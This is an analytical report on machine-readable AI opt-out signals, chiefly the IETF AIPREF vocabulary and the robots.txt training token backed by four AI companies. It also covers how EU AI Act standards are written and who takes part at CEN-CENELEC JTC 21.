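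Refusing training doesn't help with any of this, because a model can summarise a page it never saw in training. Without `ai-use` in the vocabulary, the owner of the recipe site could refuse to let her recipes be used to train a chatbot, but she couldn't refuse to let the chatbot rewrite them every day. This is the publishers' best argument, and a rule about training alone seems unlikely to address it.

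AI developers and some of their critics reply that the category is too broad. As more software comes to rely on AI, a refusal of AI use could cover translating a page, reformatting it or asking questions about it. Copyright law has traditionally left many such uses outside a publisher's control. They accept that the signal formally expresses only a preference but doubt that it would remain one. Makers of general-purpose AI models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to respect machine-readable preferences. The code mentions "any subsequent version" of the robots.txt standard, which Illyes and Thomson's draft would update.

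Open Future thinks this fear is exaggerated. The provision in the code concerns only the training of models, so it would not strengthen a refusal of AI use, and it shows that regulators can adopt part of a standard without the rest. In Montreal another participant called it naive to assume that companies could ignore the preferences, since the European Commission would probably treat an IETF standard as binding. Both sides are predicting what regulators will do, but a ready-made category would make it much easier for a regulator to enforce refusals of AI use, and publishers and AI developers both seem to know this.

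Leaving the category out would not be neutral in its effect either. Hake argued in Montreal that coarse categories benefit established companies that bundle search with AI summaries, because site owners can't accept one and refuse the other. The working group limits such arguments about market power. Its chairs announced in November 2026 that they would treat sustained antitrust arguments as out of scope and disruptive (Nottingham, 2026, *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*). Participants with such concerns can take them to the IETF's lawyers. This policy may well keep the discussion moving, but it makes it harder for publishers to explain to the group why they want a separate category.

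### Readers, researchers and archives

In *AI Preferences Signaling*, Badii, Bailey and Levy (2025) complain that publishers and AI developers have dominated the discussion. They want the IETF working group to consider other internet users, such as researchers, teachers and people with disabilities. They argue that the IETF exists to make systems work together, not to protect business models or enforce copyright. A refusal in a technical signal, they write, is "fast, quiet, and hard to contest", whereas a court would hear arguments about whether a use was lawful.

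Accessibility is their clearest case. Blind readers may rely on software that describes the pictures on a page, increasingly with AI. If the software's maker obeys a site's broad refusal of AI use, these readers lose the descriptions, even if the site's owner wasn't thinking of them. In Montreal, a speaker noted that most disabled people use ordinary commercial tools, so an exception for specialised software wouldn't protect them. Another speaker mentioned the Marrakesh Treaty, in which governments agreed that copyright should not prevent people from making accessible copies of books for blind readers.

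Researchers and archives may have a legal right to analyse or preserve a page even if its owner has refused, but a small archive can't afford a lawyer to confirm this, while a large AI company can. Badii and colleagues also report that sites trying to keep out commercial crawlers have blocked non-profit ones. For example, the 2024 End of Term Archive's crawlers couldn't reach some US government websites.

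Their fourth objection concerns sites that don't own what they host. A large platform may host the work of millions of people and set one rule for all of them with a single line in its robots.txt. The orchid photographer is harmed by this. Badii and colleagues imagine another case, a digital dictionary of an endangered language whose host blocks all AI systems, so the people trying to revive the language can't use AI tools that support it.

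Supporters of broad categories replied in Montreal that publishers, too, want disabled people to be able to read their work. They said publishers needed broad terms because they often can't tell who is crawling their sites or why. They also argued that policymakers wanted a way for people to opt out of data mining, so if the IETF didn't define such a category, someone else would. One speaker added that robots.txt already lets a site refuse everything, whether or not that is wise.

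The objections are weaker against the September 2026 draft than they were against "automated processing". Spam filters and tools that detect abusive language only classify text, so they fall outside both `train-ai` and `ai-use`. Storing a page in an archive doesn't involve a generative model. The signal could even help archives, because a site owner who can refuse training in robots.txt has less reason to block every crawler she doesn't recognise, provided she trusts AI companies to respect the refusal.

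The objection about platforms still applies in full, because the most restrictive statement takes precedence. The remedy that Badii and colleagues propose for users would also take a side. They want people to be able to use general-purpose tools for any lawful activity "regardless of preferences to the contrary". This would leave people who read with the help of a chatbot considerably better off than the current draft does, but the recipe site owner's refusal of AI use would not bind the people most likely to want a summary of her recipes.

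The draft tries to separate these cases by excluding material that the user provides directly. It doesn't count as AI use when a blind reader copies a recipe into a chatbot and asks it to read out the ingredients, but it does when the chatbot finds the recipe by itself. The group hasn't decided whether it counts when she pastes in the page's address and the chatbot fetches the text. EDRLab, a publishing technology organisation, notes that users who provide material directly arguably take responsibility for it, but that Adobe's Firefly software checks preferences even then. Publishers fear that an exception for addresses would let chatbots fetch any page whose link a user had typed. Without one, the blind reader would have to copy the text herself, which may be what she needs help with. Participants were still discussing accessibility use cases on the IETF mailing list in November 2026.

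## Who decides which opt-out signal takes effect?

While the working group was still arguing about AI use, four large companies agreed on a signal that does not cover it. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour the same robots.txt entry as a refusal of AI training. That afternoon Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, told the IETF mailing list that he had written the specification and that his company was already building support for it, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

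### How the shared token works

Until then, a website's owner who wanted to refuse training had to list each company's crawler or control by name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI and ClaudeBot for Anthropic, and extend the list whenever a new one appeared. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go. He calls this name a "policy token". The owner of the recipe site, who doesn't mind companies training on her oldest recipes, could write:

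```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /old/
```

As with `Content-Usage`, the rule with the longest matching path applies, so she refuses training everywhere except under `/old/`. A company that honours the entry may still fetch all her pages, but it should not train a generative model on those outside `/old/`.

The best argument for this design is that it works with software companies already run. Crawlers already have code that checks whether robots.txt allows a named crawler to visit a given page, and a company can run the same code with the token in place of the name. The working group's own method needs a new kind of line, `Content-Usage`, and Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that Google's software drops lines it doesn't recognise. Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF who now runs the Knight-Georgetown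 Institute, criticises the announcement but accepts that many deployed crawlers could read the token sooner, and that this would spare site owners from updating an ever-growing list.

Borrowing the old grammar can make a missing preference look like permission, though. Under the ordinary rules of robots.txt, a crawler may fetch any page that no line forbids. Suppose a newspaper uses the token to refuse training on its `/opinion/` pages and doesn't mention its news pages. Software that follows the old logic will return "allowed" for the news pages, and a company could take this as consent. With `Content-Usage`, the answer for those pages would be "unknown". Participants soon noticed the problem. In a message of 5 November in the IETF (2026) mailing-list archive, one asked how "no preference", "default 'allowed'" and "preference in favor" differ.

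Older refusals also don't carry over. Many sites have an entry that uses an asterisk in place of a name to tell all crawlers to stay out. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, explains that Kelley's draft doesn't count such an entry as a preference about training, even if the site has shut out every robot for ten years. This is defensible, since many owners wrote those entries to save bandwidth or keep pages out of search. But the people who most clearly wanted to be left alone have to edit their files again to opt out of training.

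### One line, four readings

The companies agreed on the token but not on everything they would do when they found it.

| Company | When it will start | What a refusal will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only; a separate setting covers AI answers |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of Gemini models and also grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, unless the site has its own rule for Google-Extended |
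| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training; its existing crawler controls stay in force |
| Anthropic | No date, though work has begun | Training, as the draft defines it |

Google interprets the token most broadly. The draft uses AIPREF's definition of training, which excludes grounding. But *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's plan to treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended, a single switch that covers both training and grounding. If the recipe writer refuses training, her pages will therefore also stop appearing as sources in Gemini Apps, Google's chatbot. She can restore them by adding a line that allows Google-Extended, but that also permits training. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and still allow grounding.

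Microsoft, by contrast, separates AI training from search grounding. Its new grounding setting applies page by page and defaults to "allow". *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a middle option that lets Microsoft's own products use a page but blocks the grounding services it sells to other businesses from doing so. The AIPREF vocabulary doesn't offer a choice this fine-grained.

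Microsoft's transition to its new settings is harsher on publishers than the settings themselves. Since 2023, publishers have been able to limit Microsoft's AI uses of their pages with two tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Microsoft will stop reading the tags for this purpose on 1 March 2027, but according to Sasson, it will disregard them across a whole site as soon as it detects either of the new preferences there. A newspaper that relied on NoArchive to stay out of Copilot's answers could find its articles back in them if it adds the shared token to refuse training but doesn't set the new grounding preference. From 15 December, publishers who know they need to can record a temporary grounding preference.

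OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* leaves a smaller gap. It says existing controls "will continue to apply and be respected", but doesn't explain which rule takes effect if a site permits GPTBot and refuses training through the token.

### A standard without the standards body

People submit over a thousand individual drafts to the IETF each year. Kelley's has no formal standing, and the working group had not considered it when the companies made their announcements. The group had sessions scheduled at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November, and its chairs were polling participants about another meeting in February 2027. On 28 November, Phillips (2026) still described Kelley's text in *One Signal, Three Decisions* as an individual draft.

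Cooper argues that this may not matter, because if the four companies read the token and site owners update their files to match, it will become the usual way to refuse training whatever the IETF decides. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objected more strongly, calling it "the antithesis" of the standards process (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). His complaint has some force, but the IETF has always valued working software, and companies often build a proposal before the group approves it. This case is unusual because the companies announcing support include those the signal is supposed to restrain.

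Cooper's second criticism is that the token doesn't give sites a simple way to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". Google and Microsoft, which account for nearly all web search, could have offered one. Using AIPREF's definition of search would have committed both companies to treating summaries as something other than search.

The token doesn't cover AI answers either, and Cooper notes that the industry's attention has moved from training to what models do with pages afterwards. Kelley could reply that a narrow signal next year is better than a complete one that never arrives. Google similarly described the token in its announcement as a way to use the agreed definition while discussion of the rest continues. That is a reasonable defence of the draft but a weaker one of Google, which didn't need anyone's agreement to offer separate switches for training and grounding.

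Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for independent websites, called the token "window dressing". The four companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other firms' scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A company could obey every opt-out signal its own crawler encounters and still train on copies of the same pages collected by someone else. Bannister still thought the token was worth having as one more control.

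### The rival signals

Publishers had several other formats to choose from before October, and they differ more in who controls them than in technical difficulty.

| Format | Who controls it | What it can express | Legal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Signals | Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for millions of sites | Yes or no to search, AI input and AI training, in robots.txt | Cloudflare's accompanying text calls any restriction an express reservation of rights under EU copyright law |
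| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | The RSL Collective, a non-profit organisation that represents publishers | Permitted uses, with licence terms and prices | AI companies need to accept the licence to use the material |
| TDMRep | A W3C community group | Whether the owner reserves the right to text and data mining, with a link to terms | A reservation under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive |
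| IPTC photo metadata | IPTC, a news industry body, using terms from the PLUS Coalition | Whether anyone may mine or train on a particular image | A statement of the rights holder's terms |
| C2PA metadata | An industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; a separate group now looks after the opt-out | Separate answers for data mining, training and inference, attached to a signed file | A record of the signer's preference, with no legal claim of its own |

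All five can be called neutral in the sense that they let an owner say yes or no, but each group built in the distinctions its own members cared about. RSL has fields for payment because publishers wanted to be paid. TDMRep began with European publishers who needed to comply with a European law, so its basic signal is a single yes or no to all text and data mining. A newspaper that wants to permit spam filters but refuse chatbots has to say so in its linked terms.

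The two metadata formats would suit the orchid photographer because her preference, unlike a robots.txt rule, would stay with the picture when somebody copied it to another site. However, many platforms strip metadata from uploaded images, and a crawler has to open each file to find what remains.

An intermediary can set the opt-out signal for many site owners at once. When Cloudflare introduced its Content Signals format in September 2025, it added the signals to the robots.txt files of more than 3.8 million domains whose owners had already asked it to manage those files. The entry permitted search, refused training and left AI input blank. Cloudflare had good grounds for refusing training, since it had offered the service as a way to block it. But because the owners accepted one company's package, the figure is not evidence that they compared the three categories and chose that combination.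 *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), an individual draft that Cloudflare's engineers submitted to the IETF, had an expiry date of April 2026.

More than 1,500 media organisations and technology companies had endorsed RSL by December 2025, when the collective published version 1.0, but no leading AI developer had agreed to pay under it. The working group's own format had even fewer users. The website-auditing company Lumar reported in *AIPREF Content-Usage* in August 2026 that the half of the specification covering robots.txt and headers had lapsed, and that only its authors' demonstrations used it.

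So by the end of 2026, AI companies had committed most strongly to the token, the format with the least formal standing. A publisher choosing on practical grounds would probably use it, even if she preferred RSL's terms or AIPREF's categories.

### When the law steps in

A voluntary signal can acquire legal force if a law refers to it. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. In the hundred-website example, European law therefore treats the ninety silent owners as having permitted mining, whereas AIPREF leaves their position open. Springer objects that Kelley's draft treats training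 as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Kelley says that silence expresses no preference, but in Europe the result is much the same as the one Springer objects to.

Courts then decide which statements count. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that publishers who had named several AI crawlers in robots.txt hadn't thereby reserved their rights against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company that wasn't on the list. A token that names a use instead of a crawler would avoid this problem, at least for AI training. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court rejected a claim by the photographer Robert Kneschke, whose picture agency had banned automated programs in its website's written terms. The court held that such wording hadn't been machine-readable in 2021, when LAION, a non-profit that builds datasets, downloaded his picture. The validity of a refusal in plain English therefore depends partly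 on how well software can read English, and AI companies know more about that than photographers do.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for both AI companies and publishers. This gives the IETF unusual influence over a European commitment. Signatories also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols that a standards organisation has adopted, or that are technically sound, widely used by rights holders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. The European Commission has a say in which protocols qualify, and in December 2025 it began a consultation on them, aiming to publish a list.

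It isn't obvious where the token fits. RFC 9309 describes rules for named crawlers, not for uses, and Kelley's draft is not a later version of it. The token might instead qualify as a widely used protocol, and the four companies' support would make that easier to argue. Google says the proposal is consistent with the Code because the Code recognises robots.txt as a primary way to express preferences. The Code does recognise the file, but that doesn't settle whether a company must obey this entry in it. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, hasn't committed to the token either.

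American law gives the signal much less support. In December 2025, a federal judge hearing the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI held that ignoring robots.txt did not amount to bypassing a technical barrier, and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. According to Southern (2026), in *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper*, Google holds that training on the public web should remain fair use, with opt-outs available. OpenAI published a post called "Fair use benefits everyone" on the day it announced support for the token. On this view, opt-outs are a courtesy to publishers that the companies could withdraw.

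The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, instead regulated one company's conduct without choosing a format. Google told the CMA in March 2026 that it was developing specific controls, and by June the CMA had imposed a binding requirement, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google could not demote publishers in its ordinary search rankings for opting out. The CMA was dealing with one company and could ask what its products did, so no working group had to agree on a term for "AI Overviews".

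This approach also has limits. The requirement doesn't bind Google's AI rivals, as Google complained, and a British regulator can't make Google keep the switch in Brazil. The recipe writer also needs to know what she would lose by opting out, but when the switch appeared, only Google had the figures she needed. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, a news digest by configdeck, notes that Google's new reports showed how often AI features displayed a site but not how many people clicked through.

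### Do crawlers obey, and do publishers ask?

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the token because none of the four companies has said it is live. Studies of ordinary robots.txt rules give some idea of what to expect.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tracked 130 self-identified bots over 40 days using web logs from the researchers' own university. During that time, the researchers changed a site's robots.txt from asking crawlers to slow down to telling them to stay away. Bots were less likely to comply as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Because the researchers controlled the rules, they could see whether bots changed their behaviour in response, which ordinary traffic counts can't show. But a single university's websites may not attract the same crawlers as a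 newspaper's, and bots that identify themselves accurately are probably better behaved than those that don't.

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has an interest in the result. Several AI companies also argue that robots.txt doesn't apply when a user asks a chatbot to open a page, so they may regard some of the requests TollBit counts as violations as visits by readers.

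More recently, ScalePost, which tracks how AI systems use publishers' sites, counted roughly a billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of the four companies behind the token, across more than 50 publisher properties. Abu-Fadel reports that 0.15 per cent of these requests were for robots.txt. A crawler doesn't need to reread the file before every page, so the low share doesn't by itself mean that the crawlers checked it too rarely. It amounts to 1.5 million readings, or about 1,000 a day for each property if there were 50 of them. That is plenty to keep up with changes, if the readings were spread evenly. The figure doesn't show whether the crawlers then followed the file's instructions.

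Among publishers, large organisations use the controls far more than individuals do. The marketing company BuzzStream checked the robots.txt files of 100 leading British and American news sites and reported in January 2026 that 79 per cent blocked at least one training crawler. Only 46 per cent blocked Google-Extended, the lowest figure for any training control in the study. Publishers may have worried about offending Google, which sends them most of their readers, although Google says the control doesn't affect search rankings.

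Artists are in a much weaker position. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and examined more than 1,100 artists' websites. Nearly all the artists wanted a way to deter AI crawlers, but more than 60 per cent were unfamiliar with robots.txt. Over three-quarters of the websites were on hosting platforms, most of which didn't let their customers edit the file. Squarespace offered a simple switch for deterring AI crawlers, which 17 per cent of the artists on the platform had turned on. The lack of an opt-out is therefore very weak evidence that an artist doesn't mind being crawled. The findings also suggest that the shared token will help artists mainly if hosting companies add a button for it, and those companies will then decide its default setting.

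The same researchers found that most crawlers run by large companies respected robots.txt, and that blocking crawlers at the network level worked more reliably than robots.txt requests. This gives Cloudflare and its competitors a power that opt-out signals lack, because blocking doesn't depend on how a crawler's operator interprets a request. But blocking is cruder, because once a network has delivered a page, it can't allow the page to be used for search while preventing its use for training.

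### Neutral wording and selective obedience

The content of Kelley's draft is nearly neutral on whether AI companies should train on other people's work. An owner can say yes or no for any page, and the software looks up both answers in the same way. The token should help publishers compared with the separate lists they kept before, especially publishers too small to follow the news about crawlers. It may even hurt the companies that honour it, since Meta can still train on pages that its rivals leave out.

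The effect looks different when compared with what would have happened if the same four companies had backed the AIPREF vocabulary. Publishers could then have refused AI answers as well as training, in terms that meant the same thing everywhere. Instead, Google and Microsoft keep their own controls over AI answers, with their own defaults and groupings. The token's wording didn't cause this, and a better draft from the working group wouldn't have prevented it, because nobody could oblige the companies to follow the draft.

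If every company had to honour any clear statement of preference, in any format, a format with neutral content could have a nearly neutral effect, because it would matter much less whose format was most widely adopted. As long as companies can choose which signals to honour, they will tend to choose ones they find acceptable, and owners will adapt what they ask for to the signals that companies obey. The Commission's list could weaken the companies' advantage by including formats they would not have chosen, but it would also let the Commission exclude formats.

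## Who gets to write the standards, and does it change them?

The four companies behind the shared token could choose their own signal because no law required a different one. The EU leaves companies less freedom over AI systems it considers high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its AI Act states their makers' duties in general terms, and a committee of experts is turning those duties into detailed standards. Regulators assume that a company following an approved standard has met the corresponding duty unless somebody shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"), so the committee is filling in part of the law.

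The committee, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. JTC 21 is much harder to join than an IETF working group, though taking part in either requires more time than most people affected by AI can spare.

### Who may take part, and who does

| Venue | Who may take part | Main costs | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Time, and travel for those who attend in person | Drafts, mailing lists and minutes, free |
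| W3C | People appointed by member organisations, and some invited experts | An annual fee, and time | Drafts and finished standards, free |
| ISO/IEC | National delegations, and organisations a committee admits as liaisons | Time, travel and paid documents | Finished standards, usually for a price |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts sent by national bodies, and four EU-funded interest groups | Time and travel | Drafts during a public enquiry; working papers are confidential |

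Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that IETF participants work on mailing lists and at three meetings a year in different cities. The owner of the recipe site could join the AIPREF list this afternoon, but she would have to follow nearly two years of argument. To attend meetings in Zürich or Toronto in person, she would also have to pay for a flight and a hotel. An engineer at a search company can do the same work during office hours.

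The IETF has no membership roll, so nobody can say exactly what share of its participants come from a given region or employer. Meeting registrations, mailing list messages and draft authorship each cover a different group of people. AIPREF's draft authors are easy to identify. Martin Thomson works for the browser maker Mozilla, Paul Keller for Open Future and Gary Illyes for Google. The group's meetings have also drawn publishers' representatives, AI developers, an independent blogger and people speaking for disabled readers. Badii and colleagues complain that publishers and AI developers dominate, and readers can check this by counting participants in the public archive.

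Corinne Cath, whose interviews helped explain why human rights guidelines made so little headway at the IETF, thinks its meeting culture is a barrier to participation. In *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023), she argues that the open procedures hide an abrasive style of argument in a community made up mostly of men, and that newcomers without informal contacts struggle to get a hearing. Observation and interviews are good ways to find out what puts people off, but they can't establish how many people left, or never came, because of it.

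The W3C sets membership fees by an organisation's size and country, and a large company in a rich country pays tens of thousands of dollars a year. Charging for membership keeps most individuals from voting, but it also means the W3C can publish a list of its members.

The members of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, are countries. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, had 51 participating and 26 observing members in November 2025, according to figures Hennessy and Mügge took from ISO's website for *European standardization in flux*. These figures count countries with a seat, not the people doing the work. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. One called AI the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. But interviewees also reported that richer countries sent much larger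 delegations, while members from the Global South often abstained. They considered civil society and small companies under-represented too. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures.

Some interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. Each committee helps decide one country's vote, so a company with offices in eight countries could have employees on eight committees, while a charity with one office could have staff on only one. But OpenAI was reportedly almost absent, so a company's size doesn't reliably predict how much it participates.

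JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee's work. In response to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is the main public claim about who the experts work for, and it comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025.

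The Commission gave no response rate. If 200 people answered and 110 of them came from outside industry, the questionnaire would be very weak evidence about the other 800. It is also unclear how many of the "independents" are consultants with industry clients. The questionnaire also covered nationality and gender, but the results are on a platform that requires a login. Even the Commission can't use that platform to find out who employs an expert, because it shows only the national body that appointed them.

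A headcount of the people writing standards would be misleading because some have far more time for the work than others. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid industry specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Its annual grants average €1.65 million for the small-business group, €1.37 million for the consumer group, €833,000 for the environmental group and €366,000 for the trade unions, but the money has to cover their work on every kind of standard. In Europe, the four are entitled to join standards committees, but ISO and IEC committees have turned down applications from three of them, according to an EU expert forum report that Hennessy and Mügge quote. This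 matters in Europe too, because about 20 of SC 42's AI projects feed into the standards that support the AI Act.

### What the committee has to decide

In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, the legal scholar Michael Veale lists decisions that the Commission's original proposal for the Act would leave to standards bodies. On the duty to manage risks, Veale asks which risks a standard would include, whether it would cover risks to groups as well as individuals, and whether companies would have to talk to the people affected. The same article of the proposal also requires that the risk remaining after a company's safety measures be "judged acceptable", but leaves open how much risk that is. The final Act keeps this test.

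Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications. After all the company's improvements, the software wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified applicants under 50 and 6 per cent of those over 50. The standards committee could set a maximum gap, such as one percentage point, which would keep the product off the market for now. It could instead require the company to consult older workers about what gap they would accept, or let the company decide for itself.

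JTC 21 has mostly chosen the third option. Its draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One company could therefore allow a gap of two points and another a gap of one, if each could justify its figure. An annex covers setting these criteria where fundamental rights are at stake, but it is "informative", which in a standard means it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

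There are good reasons for leaving the number out. A figure that suits a recruitment tool may make no sense for one that assists judges or monitors a telephone network. Countries also disagree about discrimination. Under an American rule of thumb, employers who interview half of male applicants should interview at least 40 per cent of female applicants, which is four-fifths of the men's rate. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that using a system built to a standard that followed this rule would be illegal in the UK.

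But letting companies decide is also a value choice, as Veale says of the proposal's open questions in general, because a software company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. An older applicant who thinks two points is too much has to overcome the presumption that the company has done its duty. The draft therefore favours the company more than a fixed limit of one point would. It may well still help the applicant more than having no standard, since the company has to set a criterion and be ready to defend it.

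The Act's duty of human oversight raises a similar problem. People supervising a system need to know when to distrust it, and Veale asks whether 80 per cent confidence should trigger a red warning. A low threshold would let more errors through, and a high one would produce so many warnings that people might start ignoring them. The committee decides which failure is worse if it picks a figure, but if it leaves the figure to companies, Veale writes, it hasn't really produced a standard.

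Many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that standards bodies are equipped for questions like these, because participants have to put their disagreements in technical terms. One ISO/IEC report on AI treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and doesn't deal directly with the concept of fairness. That gives engineers something to measure, but software could accurately predict whom a firm's managers would have hired and still reproduce their prejudices.

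Roberts and Ziosi recommend that standards bodies stick to established issues and general procedures and leave detailed tests to faster organisations such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. This would probably produce better tests sooner. It would also move some of the value choices to organisations that, by their own account, work more closely with AI companies.

### The dispute over speed

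JTC 21 fell badly behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip its final vote if the Enquiry, an earlier stage of comments and voting, went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measures exceptional and temporary, and promised that the Enquiry would stay open to everyone.

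It also explained that if a standard skipped the vote, the committee would deal with comments from the Enquiry in the next version. The Enquiry is the only stage when people outside the committee can formally comment on a draft, so putting off those comments sacrifices a lot for speed. For example, a group representing older workers could ask for a limit on the age gap in recruitment software, and companies could meanwhile rely on a version that didn't take the request into account.

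Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. The case for hurrying was that the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the Act required, which is easier for a company with a large legal department. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay reduces the pressure on the committee, but people harmed by high-risk systems will wait longer for the Act's protection.

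The first standard is now in use. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and companies have been able to rely on it since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. CEN's catalogue entry for it, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal approval vote that closed in June, so CEN-CENELEC apparently didn't use the shortcut for this standard. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity only went out for enquiry in May.

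In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also make it easier for small firms to take part and clarify when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications", which it issues itself.

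### How the Commission keeps control

Hennessy and Mügge argue that the Commission needs outside experts to write detailed rules, but that the rules are too political for it to give up control of them. It therefore keeps influence in several ways. It drafts the request that sets out what the committee must cover and by when, and it helps fund the standards bodies. Since a 2022 change in the law, only national standards bodies may decide on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinationals had too many votes, particularly in ETSI, the third European standards organisation.

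Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They have no vote and don't draft standards, but they explain the Act and point out problems early. Experts presumably listen, because the Commission decides at the end whether a standard gives companies the presumption of conformity. Outside consultants usually carry out the assessment behind that decision, but for AI the Commission is doing it itself.

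Hennessy and Mügge consider the October 2025 shortcut perhaps the most striking intervention if pressure from the Commission led to it, but they don't establish that it did. Their study draws on more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews, so other researchers can check only part of it. They also warn that heavy interference could damage trust in European standards, and report that national bodies, including the American one, have expressed concern about the shortcut.

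Unlike a multinational's standards department, the Commission answers to an elected parliament, so its involvement may make the process fairer to people who don't take part in it. The process still isn't neutral, because the Commission has its own aims.

Hennessy and Mügge describe an American ambition to lead the world in AI standards and a Chinese ambition to become a "rule-maker". Solow-Niederman (2023), in *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, compared examples from the EU, China and the United States and concluded that in none of them were standards objective or neutral. In each case, people made value choices under the political and economic pressures of their own institutions. She also argued that the more openly standard-setters admit to making political choices, the less reason other countries have to copy their standards, because part of a standard's appeal is that it seems to offer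 one best method that any country can adopt.

### Does attendance change the text?

In the clearest documented case, Europeans rejected an international definition of risk. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, addresses risks to the organisation's own operations, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. If a bank's software unfairly refuses loans, the first approach focuses on fines and lost customers, and the second on the applicants who were refused.

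Members of JTC 21 objected to the international definition, and the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't support the Act's duty on quality management. JTC 21 wrote its own standard instead. Its separate draft on risk management is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". We can therefore identify the objectors, their objection and the different wording that followed. But the objectors had the support of the Act and of a Commission that could refuse approval, so the case is poor evidence that a more diverse committee would have changed anything without that support.

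AIPREF's records link people to changes in wording more directly. The rule that search excerpts must be verbatim was dropped after the Toronto poll, and a group with more publishers might have voted differently. The evidence is slightly weaker for the switch from "no preference" to "unknown", which followed Chris Needham's objection, because other people may have asked for it too.

Much of the other evidence is only correlation. For example, the small-business group leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for quality management. If the resulting standard is easy for small firms to use, the reason could be the group's leadership or the Commission's request. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees describe how large companies can gain influence through national committees, but the study doesn't trace any particular clause to those companies. Companies also send more people to the committees that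 matter most to their business, so heavy attendance doesn't prove that they got what they wanted.

To settle such questions, researchers would need each draft, the comments on it, and the commenters' names and employers. The IETF publishes nearly all of this, although participants don't always state their employer. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, and under their code of conduct experts may not reveal who said what without permission. Confidentiality may encourage frank discussion, but it prevents outsiders from testing Corporate Europe Observatory's accusation or the Commission's denial.

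Broader participation also has drawbacks. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that newcomers who could attend only occasionally had reopened questions the others had nearly settled. A volunteer with five hours a week is more likely to do this than a full-time specialist, so a committee that prioritises speed will tend to favour specialists.

### The case for having companies in the room

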